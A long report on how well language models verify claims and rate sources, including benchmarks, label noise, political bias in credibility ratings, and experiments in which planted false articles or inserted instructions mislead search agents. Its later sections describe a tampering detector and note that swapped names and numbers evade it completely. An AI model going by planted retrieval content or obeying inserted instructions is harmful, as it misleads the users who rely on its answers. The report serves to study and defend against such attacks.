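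| | True claims rejected, per 100 | False claims accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets | 18 | 23 |
| RAGTruth (AI text based on documents) | 15 | 9 |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 5 | 42 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims and their sources) | 29 | 7 |
| ExpertQA (AI answers to experts' questions) | 40 | 41 |

Giving each claim equal weight instead would lower the false acceptances from 23 to about 17, because 58% of the unsupported claims come from three datasets (REVEAL, RAGTruth and FactCheck-GPT) where the system accepts only 9% to 15% of them. The differences between datasets matter more than the weighting. On news summaries the system accepts almost everything, including 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. A faulty summary is typically a long passage with one wrong detail, and bad web pages are often similar.

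These rates also make it very hard to certify whole pages. Under the strict rule from the earlier 20-claim example, a model that wrongly rejects 18% of true claims would reject about 98% of pages whose 20 claims are all true.

### Finding the evidence as well

Other benchmarks supply only the claim, so the system has to search for evidence. The first large one was FEVER, from 2018, with about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system has to find the relevant sentences and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. FEVER established the usual sequence of retrieving evidence and then judging it, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). But its claims are artificial, and Wikipedia is its only source.

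AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real-world claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes, and has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. All evidence must predate the claim, so a system can't simply look up the later fact-check.

Chen and colleagues report some of the best recent results on the development set, which researchers use for tuning and comparison. They turned the news agency AFP's fact-checking guidelines into instructions that a model can consult as it searches and judges. This raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, with 76.9% accuracy, but its macro-F1 was only 47.7%. For each label, F1 combines the share of that label's claims that the system finds with the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average over all four labels, counting each equally.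 It is lower than accuracy here because the system does much better on the common labels than on the rare ones.

In AVeriTeC's latest competition on text claims, held in 2025, the winning team scored 33.17% on 1,000 new claims. A correct verdict counts only if the system's evidence covers more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence, so the score can be lower than the system's accuracy. Entrants could use only open models that fit on a single graphics card with 23 GB of memory, and had an average of one minute per claim.

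The scores also depend heavily on how a program compares the two sets of evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints the results under an older formula, which gives the team's system 41% and a rival called EFC 49%. Under the new formula, EFC gets 20%. Human raters judged almost 80% of the sampled evidence mostly or very relevant, but about 18% covered none of the reference evidence. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can happen when a system finds a different but valid way of checking the claim.

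The results by label are more worrying for gatekeeping. The winner got credit for 40% of refuted claims but only 18% of supported ones, and no entrant exceeded 10% on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Numerical claims were the hardest type.

In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine text and images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 54.55%. This is higher than the 2025 score, but the threshold for evidence was lower, so the increase doesn't show that systems improved.

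| | Claims tested | Labels | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 29,320 | 2 | 79.5% balanced accuracy |
| AVeriTeC development set | 491, without duplicates | 4 | 76.9% accuracy |
| AVeriTeC competition, 2025 | 1,000 | 4 | 33.2% correct with adequate evidence |
| AVerImaTeC competition, 2026 | 352 | 4 | 54.6% correct with adequate evidence |

### How much bad evidence hurts

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Poor evidence can be worse than none. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about the climate, the study's Llama models were less accurate when given keyword search results with the claim than when given the claim alone.

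Pavlíček and colleagues separated errors in finding evidence from errors in judging it by running the same claims against a small and a large collection of documents. The small one contained little besides the annotators' evidence. The large one was all of Wikipedia for FEVER claims and, for each AVeriTeC claim, its full set of archived web pages. With the large collection, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC and from 81% to 62% on FEVER. With the small collection, the model made 62 errors on claims that had reference evidence, and in 56 of those cases it had all of that evidence in view.

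The program became overconfident when it could search all of Wikipedia. The annotators had labelled 65 of the Wikipedia claims "not enough information". The program got 49 of these right with the small collections, which often contained nothing on the subject, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. In almost all the new errors, the model found text on the same subject and labelled the claim supported or refuted. A gatekeeper on the open web will also nearly always find text on the subject of a claim.

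More searching didn't clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches, making 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, gained four points on FEVER and six on AVeriTeC but lost five on FEVER 2.0, a set of deliberately tricky claims. These differences could be due to chance. The agent used a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra searches.

### Wrong and disputed labels

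Scores on LLM-AggreFact have barely moved in two years. Bergeron and colleagues list two 2024 models, GPT-4o at 75.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2. On ExpertQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 60.9, slightly higher than GauntletScore's 59.98. Models have improved greatly at most other tasks over the same period, so the labels are probably part of the problem.

Seo, Han and colleagues checked 1,749 examples, most of them from LLM-AggreFact's datasets, for wrong labels and ambiguity. Four language models judged every example, and other models screened those where one of the four disagreed with the human label. People inspected the remaining 344 and found that 117 of the 1,749 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

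After the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, and MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a similar check, in which 32 of 36 disagreements between a checker and the benchmark labels looked like label noise.

The true error rates are therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower, than those in the table of errors per 100 claims. But the cleaned-up scores may overstate the models' accuracy. People inspected an example only if a model had disagreed with its label, so a wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in. Removing ambiguous examples also makes the test easier than checking web pages, where a gatekeeper has to handle ambiguous claims too. Even if half of the false rejections were labelling errors, the gatekeeper would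 still reject about 85% of the pages with 20 true claims.

### Claims the model has already met

A model can recognise a claim from its training data instead of checking it. Every claim in AVeriTeC's development set dates from October 2020 or earlier, so the training data of today's models probably covers many of them.

Models can also predict whether a claim is true from its wording. Usmanova and colleagues trained models on claims alone, and one of them had the highest accuracy on ClimateCheck, at 61.8%. It outperformed the two top systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which used evidence.

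The usual way to avoid testing models on facts they already know is to use claims published after their training ended. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* with 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then measured how closely the facts matched those in the human fact-checkers' article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims exceeded the threshold on all three measures of similarity, which suggests that the model already had the facts needed to check them.

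This happens because new claims are often about old facts. One, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. That was in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Models knew that he was born in 2006 and that senators have to be at least 30. (Strictly, this shows that he couldn't serve, not that he made no announcement.)

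The team then gave the models web search and compared their results on familiar and unfamiliar claims. All six did better on the familiar claims, by up to 10.9 points in accuracy and 11.3 in macro-F1. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because more people have written about familiar claims, which may also make them easier to look up.

On 154 claims that seemed unfamiliar to all six models, accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%. Because 68% of the claims were false, answering "refuted" every time would have been more accurate than any of the models. The comparison is a little unfair, because that strategy would have a macro-F1 of only about 27%, while the models scored between 39% and 56%. Still, this is a poor result for models with access to the web, though newer ones might do better.

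A gatekeeper can reasonably use facts it learned in training, such as facts about the walrus, to decide whether to pass a page. But those facts can't confirm this morning's news, so scores that depend on them overstate how accurately the model can verify recent pages.

### Base rates and abstentions

In the 2025 AVeriTeC test, 71.9% of claims were refuted. Akhtar and colleagues note that this rewards systems that lean towards "refuted". In LLM-AggreFact, 22% of claims are unsupported. Applying GauntletScore's average error rates to the two base rates used earlier gives the following results:

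| | 5% of claims false | 30% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passed claims that are false | 1.4% | 11% |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 82% | 35% |

The table's figures depend on error rates staying the same when the mix of claims changes, but errors that are naturally rare may also be harder to spot. *PremiseCheck* (2026) covers 6,466 comments from peer reviews, of which 308 (4.8%) contained a factual error. Given one comment with an error and one without, GPT-5.5 would rate the one with the error as more suspect only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

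Accuracy also counts all wrong answers equally, including abstentions, which a gatekeeper can treat as rejections. In *LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news benchmark, GPT-5.2 labelled 83.24% of 1,390 fake items correctly. It labelled only three as real, and most of the other errors seem to reflect caution about sensitive political news. A gatekeeper that accepted only items labelled real would have let through 0.2% of these fakes.

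That caution also leaves some true claims unverified. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. Depending on the model, the final verdict was "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of these claims, and larger models gave that verdict no less often than smaller ones.

### Verdicts that change between runs

A gatekeeper can also give different verdicts on the same claim. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their main program twice with the randomness in the model's output turned off. With the small collections, the model's input was identical for all 293 claims, but its verdict changed on 20 of them. With the large collections, 32 of 292 verdicts changed. The team suspects that the server's reuse of stored calculations plays a part, but hasn't established the cause. Some other pairs of runs produced identical verdicts.

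These changes barely affect accuracy, because about as many verdicts become right as become wrong. With the small collections, accuracy moved by one claim per dataset. But with a gatekeeper, the same page could pass one day and fail the next, so someone who wanted a false page to pass could submit it again.

### Which benchmark is closest to the gatekeeper's task?

AVeriTeC is the benchmark closest to a gatekeeper's task. It uses real-world claims, and the 2025 version supplies an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, with readable text from 593 of them. A system has to find the useful pages among many irrelevant ones. LLM-AggreFact has far more claims but tests only how well a system judges them against evidence it is given.

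AVeriTeC still omits much of a gatekeeper's job. A gatekeeper receives a whole page, while AVeriTeC provides individual claims that annotators extracted and rewrote to make sense alone. The organisers dropped any claim that annotators still disagreed about after a second round. They also put the annotators' evidence into every document collection, so the answer is always there, whereas the web may not contain it.

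The test also contains no false documents planted to mislead the system. Its distractors come from searches with altered names, dates and events, so they are off-topic rather than deceptive. FEVER 2.0 does include claims written to fool fact-checkers, but its evidence is still ordinary Wikipedia text.

A closer test would use pages that a search engine returns for real questions. People would label every claim that the answer depends on, including mundane ones that no fact-checker would pick, and the results would show false acceptances and false rejections separately.

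## Can a model judge whether a source deserves trust?

Sometimes a fact-checker has no other source to compare a claim with. For example, only the library has written about the mason's initials on Pellow Bridge, so a search for support returns nothing, even though the claim is true. News that broke an hour ago poses the same problem. A gatekeeper can reject such a claim for lack of evidence, or it can judge the claim using the information it has about the source.

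### What a gatekeeper can see of a source

The obvious signal is the reputation of the domain, the part of a web address that identifies a site. Two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), employ people to rate news sites. NewsGuard gives more than 10,000 domains a score from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted sum of nine components, including whether the site often publishes deceptive headlines (*The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*, 2025). NewsGuard does not score satirical sites or large platforms such as Facebook.

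Even a merged list covers little of the web. Lin and colleagues combined six sets of ratings, including both of these, into one score for 11,520 news domains. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found only 7,523 of those domains in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites, about 0.14% of the total. Most of the other sites don't publish news, but people ask about more than news, and a source such as a council's notice about a bridge probably has no rating.

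A gatekeeper can also look at the page itself. The page may name an author, though this helps only if the gatekeeper has information about that person. It may also cite sources, but models don't always identify them correctly. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 models on 43 news articles, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy at identifying whom the articles cited. Checking whether those people said what the articles attribute to them would be harder.

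Professional design and a sober style are weak signals, because anyone can imitate them. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) trained a small program to predict MBFC's ratings from 11 features of a site. Page design contributed nothing, and popularity contributed almost nothing. The share of the site's articles found accurate when checked contributed most.

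### How closely models match expert ratings

In the 2025 revision of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only a site's address and asked each to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the ratings with Lin and colleagues' list using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation with the experts was only 0.50. The average correlation between models was 0.79, so a second model would often repeat the first one's mistakes.

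*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found much closer agreement. Three open models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.93. The correlations may be higher because all the outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, or because the study averaged each model's answers over many prompts. Prominence alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately models rated it.

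For a gatekeeper, the kind of error matters as much as overall agreement. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models read the homepages of 2,286 news sites and classify each site as reliable or unreliable. The models caught 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, of which Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models had the most trouble with sites in the middle. Those same two models classified about three quarters of the sites rated "medium" by Media Bias/Fact Check as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly.

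The homepage added little. When Loru and colleagues supplied only the address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.77 and Gemini's from 0.86 to 0.78. The models were mostly using what they had learned about these outlets in training, which could include the expert ratings. In the German-American study, 1.8% of the explanations from GPT-OSS, one of the three models, mentioned MBFC or AllSides, which the study had used as sources of human ratings. A memorised rating is less accurate than the list it came from, so a gatekeeper might as well look up rated sites directly and use its own judgment for sites that aren't on any list.

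### New and impersonated sites

When a model has no information about a site, it often guesses from the name. Eldifrawi and colleagues give examples from two open models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Both mistook migrationcenter.co.uk for an immigration advice service and rated it medium, although MBFC rates it low. Gemma falsely described gooddaytemple.com, another low-rated site, as a food and clothing charity in Temple City, California, and invented a published address and a four-star rating from a charity-rating service. It rated quantisophy.com high after inventing an owner, a physicist with a career in volatility trading. Llama rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about it. This happened to match MBFC's rating, but the same lack of information would have counted equally against an honest new site.

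In the nine-model audit, larger models were more likely to report a site as unfamiliar. This is safer, but it leaves the gatekeeper without a rating.

Eldifrawi and colleagues instead rate a site by its articles without revealing its name. Llama 3.3 checks each article against Google results, and also looks for propaganda techniques, political bias and a deceptive headline. Recent articles count for more. An article's weight is

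w = 1 / (y_latest − y + 1),

where y is its year of publication and y_latest is the year of the site's newest article. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests, then uses the weighted totals to rate the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

The team trained the tree on about 240 sites and tested it on 60 others whose articles had all appeared after Llama's release. Half of those 60 sites were entirely new. The tree matched MBFC's rating for 92% of the 60 sites, while GPT-5.5, relying on what it knew about the sites, matched 56%. With only 60 sites, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The comparison also favours the tree, because it had learned where MBFC draws the line between low, medium and high from examples. GPT-5.5 had no such examples and no search results.

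The method is promising, but it needs enough articles from each site. act.tv had one article from 2025, weighted 1, and four from 2016, weighted 0.1 each. The new article therefore counted for 71% of the total, and one mistake about it raised the site's rating from medium to high. Fox News, which MBFC rates low, was rated highly credible because the data held only one article from it, and that article was accurate. Among the results the team checked for errors, no site with eight or more articles got a wrong rating. A new site may not have eight articles, and someone planning to publish a falsehood could publish eight accurate articles first.

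A gatekeeper rates the source because it can't check a particular claim, but to rate a new site it has to check the site's other claims. This can work because some of those claims may be easy to check, but any errors in checking them carry over into the source rating.

Models can also confuse sites that have similar addresses. Five of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's audit misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org, even though no deception was involved. A fraudster who registers an address one letter away from a newspaper's could benefit from the same confusion, especially because models rely so heavily on the address. Ordinary software that looks up the exact domain in a list would avoid this mistake, although it would report the copy as unrated rather than fake. It would also miss the break-in at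 the library in the earlier example, because the added text appears at the library's real address.

### The dispute over the ratings

All these comparisons treat the expert ratings as correct. One reason to trust the ratings is that separate organisations largely agree. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings. However, about a third of the variation in one set is still unexplained by the other, and raters who share the same assumptions could make the same mistakes.

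Turning a score into a label adds another arbitrary choice, which is where to set the cutoffs. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' score, which runs from 0 to 1, to sites shared on Telegram. It labels sites above 0.66 reliable, those from 0.33 to 0.66 questionable, and those below 0.33 unreliable. The median site scored 0.63, so a gatekeeper that passed only "reliable" sites would block more than half of them, many by a narrow margin.

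Conservative politicians in the United States accuse NewsGuard of rating right-leaning outlets lower because of their views. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to every outlet.

American readers divide along party lines. In the comparison by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the same outlets and at 0.77 with independents' trust. The correlation with Republicans' trust was −0.47, though with only 27 outlets this wasn't statistically significant. In Germany, the ratings correlated strongly with the views of people who agree with the mainstream media (0.86) and had almost no correlation with the views of those who reject them (−0.08).

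These figures show that many people don't accept the ratings, but not whether those people are right. The ratings could look biased against right-leaning outlets because they are biased, or because those outlets published more of the false stories in the sample. To find out which, reviewers would have to check articles from both sides without knowing where they came from.

Eldifrawi and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close to this. Its program had no access to site names, and it reproduced MBFC's credibility ratings mainly from the shares of articles that were factual (57% of the decision tree's total feature importance) and free of propaganda (29%). Political bias in the articles accounted for only about 5%. This supports the raters' defence, but the propaganda feature may capture some political slant because it includes loaded language and name-calling. Llama, which judged the articles,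 may also have biases of its own.

There is good evidence that models are biased beyond any bias the experts have. Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard rates as reliable, all six models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so models learn to associate right-wing vocabulary with unreliability. Words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were prominent in the models' explanations for calling a site unreliable. Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in all nine models they tested. Telling a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican strongly shifted its ratings towards that side's outlets.

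Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that models seem left-leaning because they follow the experts, whose ratings are closer to the views of the left. That may explain why the models agreed with Democrats in their study, but it can't explain errors measured against the experts' ratings. An operator who accepts NewsGuard's ratings as fair would still find that a model rejects too many of the conservative outlets that NewsGuard approves.

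### Whom models believe when sources disagree

Rating a site is a different task from using the rating to choose between two conflicting pages. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied that choice in 13 open models. The researchers made up people, buildings and companies so that no model could know the right answer, then wrote two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual.

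Their measure is the change in a model's answer when the sources are added:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks table A's version. If naming a government agency as the source of table A raised that probability from 50% to 62%, the preference would be 12 points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

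Taken together, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either of the other two. All 13 leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. They also preferred a table from any source, even a random username, to one marked "No source available", so a page can gain influence just by naming a source.

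This order is a reasonable default. On the bridge question, it would favour the council's notice over an anonymous blog. But it leaves out expertise. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more than the newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. Governments also have their own interests, and some run propaganda sites.

Asking a model whom it trusts doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with their choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons the stated preference was stronger than the one in their behaviour but pointed the same way. In 38 it pointed the opposite way. Most of the models also rarely used the option "Can't be answered" when it was available, although it was arguably the right answer to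 every question. (The tests allowed no step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped.)

Real disagreements are messier. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues searched Google for 3,180 fact-checked claims and kept 611 for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, but the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake" and planned to sue.

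The team tested three open models, using information about each outlet at different stages and taking it from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) where possible. Placing a description of the outlet beside each passage raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Deleting pages from low-rated outlets changed accuracy by less than a point. Ranking passages by both relevance and credibility lowered every model's accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points, probably because the most credible outlet often isn't the one with the relevant evidence.

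For outlets that MBFC doesn't cover, Ge and colleagues had a model research and write the description. The expanded set of descriptions raised accuracy by up to 4.9 points when the answering model could read them, but lowered it by as much as 5.6 points when the system used them to delete pages. A written description can note that an outlet is reliable on sport but unreliable on politics, a detail lost in a single score or a deletion. Chance may account for some of these small differences in accuracy, but their direction favours describing the source to the downstream model over removing the page.

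People aren't a dependable alternative. The annotators who checked the claims rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that MBFC flagged as unreliable.

### From a credible source to a true claim

A gatekeeper that rates every source correctly can still misjudge many claims. Suppose it screens 1,000 claims, 800 from good outlets that are wrong 2% of the time and 200 from poor outlets that are wrong 30% of the time. If it passes everything from the good outlets and rejects everything from the poor ones, it passes 16 false claims and rejects 140 true ones.

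| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (good outlets) | 784 | 16 |
| Rejected (poor outlets) | 140 | 60 |

Only 2% of the passed claims are false, but 70% of the rejected claims are true, and about a fifth of all the false claims get through. Better ratings can't fix this, because the ratings are already perfect. The gatekeeper can't distinguish between claims from the same outlet.

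A source rating is more useful as an estimate of the base rate of false claims. Suppose the gatekeeper also checks each claim, with GauntletScore's average error rates from the previous section (accepting 23% of false claims and rejecting 18% of true ones), and is equally accurate on good and poor outlets. About 0.6% of the claims that pass the check are then false for the good outlets, compared with 11% for the poor ones, so a pass deserves far more confidence when the claim comes from a good outlet. For an unknown site, the gatekeeper can't determine which figure applies.

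Errors by good outlets can also do disproportionate harm because other sites repeat them. In 2025 the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au falsely reported that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, which documented the case, had rated them 75 and 100 out of 100. The story filled search results, and chatbots repeated it as fact. A gatekeeper that relied on NewsGuard's ratings would have passed both articles.

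### Copies that look like confirmation

When a source is doubtful, checking whether other sites agree helps more if those sites got their information independently. Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and a site is four times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent sites would raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth without checking, the odds would be only 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that the claim is false. The two history sites that give 1931 for Pellow Bridge copied the date without checking it.

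Models respond to copying in almost exactly the wrong way. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting a government agency's table against a conflicting one from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 |

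All 13 models switched from the government's version to the social media one when the social media table appeared twice, whether the copies came from one user or two. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had nearly as much effect as adding a second user's copy. Naming two users above a single table does claim a second supporter, but it had little effect. The models' choices depended on how many times the text appeared rather than how many people supported it.

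An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences. Training worked better. After Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and added a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition on the choice between government and social media sources fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

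Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, and it is easy when the copies are identical. But websites reword what they copy and often don't say where it came from. A gatekeeper can look for shared errors, shared quotations, or links to a common origin, but finding none doesn't show that two pages are independent. It also shouldn't keep one copy at random, because that copy might be anonymous, and the reader would then lose the name of whoever first made the claim.

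## Which false documents does a gatekeeper catch?

One false page can make a model answer wrongly even when a search also returns true ones. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured this effect in four invented internets with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. GPT-5 wrote the articles, which covered made-up laws, companies and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. Six models searched these sites to answer 587 questions, ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the first results.

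One question was about the maximum fine for running an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study, and said the lower figure was left over from a draft of the law. In one run, GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 gave the same answer even though it had also read true articles.

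Across all the questions, the false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 took about 6.5 search and reading steps per question with or without the article, so it did almost no extra checking when sources conflicted. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That comparison covers only 50 questions from one of the four worlds, and people answered each question both with and without the article, so memory may have helped them. Shah and Ozgur use it only to show that the answers can be found.

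GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the other five models are older. More recent models fared no better on *DRNOISE* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but no document states the answer. The researchers then added a trade-magazine review that names another company, Orison Fabrication, but they did not force the review to the top of the results.

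| | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

This test is harsh because only the false document states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% (in a single run) to 63%. Most facts that people look up are stated plainly somewhere, so false documents probably do less damage in ordinary use. Models also do better when they can already answer the question correctly, but GPT-5.4 and the three other recent models that Yang and colleagues tested still switched from a correct answer to the false one in 33% to 40% of cases.

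False claims mislead models less often when the source looks suspicious, but they can still do harm. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the false claim came from a trade magazine, and on 54% when it came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post. In *DeepStress* (2026), another test of search agents, several open models barely reacted when sources looked less trustworthy.

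None of these experiments included a gatekeeper. They show how much a gatekeeper could help by removing a single page, if it could identify which page to remove.

### True pages that answer a different question

Some misleading pages contain nothing false. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such texts with false ones on 959 multiple-choice questions. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a true but misplaced text gives the correct wage for 1 January 2016, while a false text gives that 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both point to the same wrong answer. The table shows how often six open models chose that answer on questions they had answered correctly without any text.

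| | True text about another date, place or subject | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| After a text with the right answer | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Before a text with the right answer | 1.4% | 38.1% |

These six models have only 8 to 32 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may do better. OLMo 2 was misled by the true text 73% of the time, compared with an average of 21% for the other five.

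A gatekeeper that judged only truth would be right to pass the 2016 wage. To stop it, the gatekeeper has to compare the page with the question, which these models did poorly. They recognised only 62% of the misplaced texts as not applying, although every text stated its date, place or subject. When Wang and colleagues told the models to answer only from text that applied, the share of misled answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined to answer.

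Adding a text with the right answer worked far better. Against true but misplaced pages, then, a gatekeeper may do more good by making sure that a suitable page is present than by hunting for unsuitable ones. False pages are harder to neutralise this way, especially when they come first. (In this experiment the first text was also the one nearest the question, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.)

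Agents that choose their own pages have the same weakness. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), adding factual documents about a closely related question lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average. Tongyi Deep Research had the largest drop, 17.3 points, and opened at least one of the added documents in 74 of 100 runs. Gemini 3 Flash opened one in only 2 runs on the same questions and lost 3.3 points.

### The Evaluation Agent and its Trust Index

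Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a gatekeeper called the Evaluation Agent and measured which kinds of false document it catches. It looks for five signs of tampering in each retrieved document:

- wording typical of planted text, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- odd formatting, such as too many capitals or suspicious repetition
- a contradiction between the document's first and second halves
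- a contradiction with the other retrieved documents
- a meaning far from the average of the retrieved documents

From these signs the agent estimates the probability of tampering for each document. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to documents that match the question closely, to get a single probability P. The Trust Index is

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F measures how strongly the documents imply the downstream model's answer, according to a small model trained for natural language inference. C measures how well the documents agree with one another. All three quantities run from 0 to 1, and the pass mark for T is 0.5.

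F has the largest weight, but it measures support rather than truth, like the check in *VerifAI*. It also runs only after the downstream model has drafted an answer, so only C and P can act as a gate before the model uses the content.

P can lower T by at most 0.25, so a page with glaring signs of tampering could still pass if F and C were high. When P exceeds 0.7, the agent therefore multiplies T by

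d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3,

which falls from 1 to 0.6 as P rises to 1. In the team's example, T is 0.59 and P is 0.9. This makes d 0.733 and the final score 0.43, which is below the pass mark.

The main test used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers. The agent handled each question twice, once with clean documents and once with a collection in which the team had altered 30% of the documents. Each run therefore had 100 samples, about 15 of them altered. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the team's reported accuracy and recall.

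| Alteration | Caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 85 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction | 15 (100%) | 1 | 99% |
| Added contradiction | 8 (53.3%) | 1 | 92% |
| Subtle change, such as a false qualifier | 3 (20%) | 0 | 88% |
| Swapped name or number | 0 (0%) | 0 | 85% |
| Mixture of the four | 6 (40%) | 0 | 91% |

Inserted instructions pushed P to about 0.99. Swapped names and numbers left P at about 0.32 and lowered the Trust Index by only 0.05 on average. A document with one number changed reads just as well as the original.

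Giri and colleagues' headline result is 91% accuracy on the mixture, which is a poor measure of the agent's performance. Since 85 of the 100 samples are clean, a program that called everything clean would score 85%. This is the same base-rate problem as in the earlier example of 10,000 pages. Balanced accuracy is 70% on the mixture and 50% on swapped names and numbers, which is no better than having no gatekeeper.

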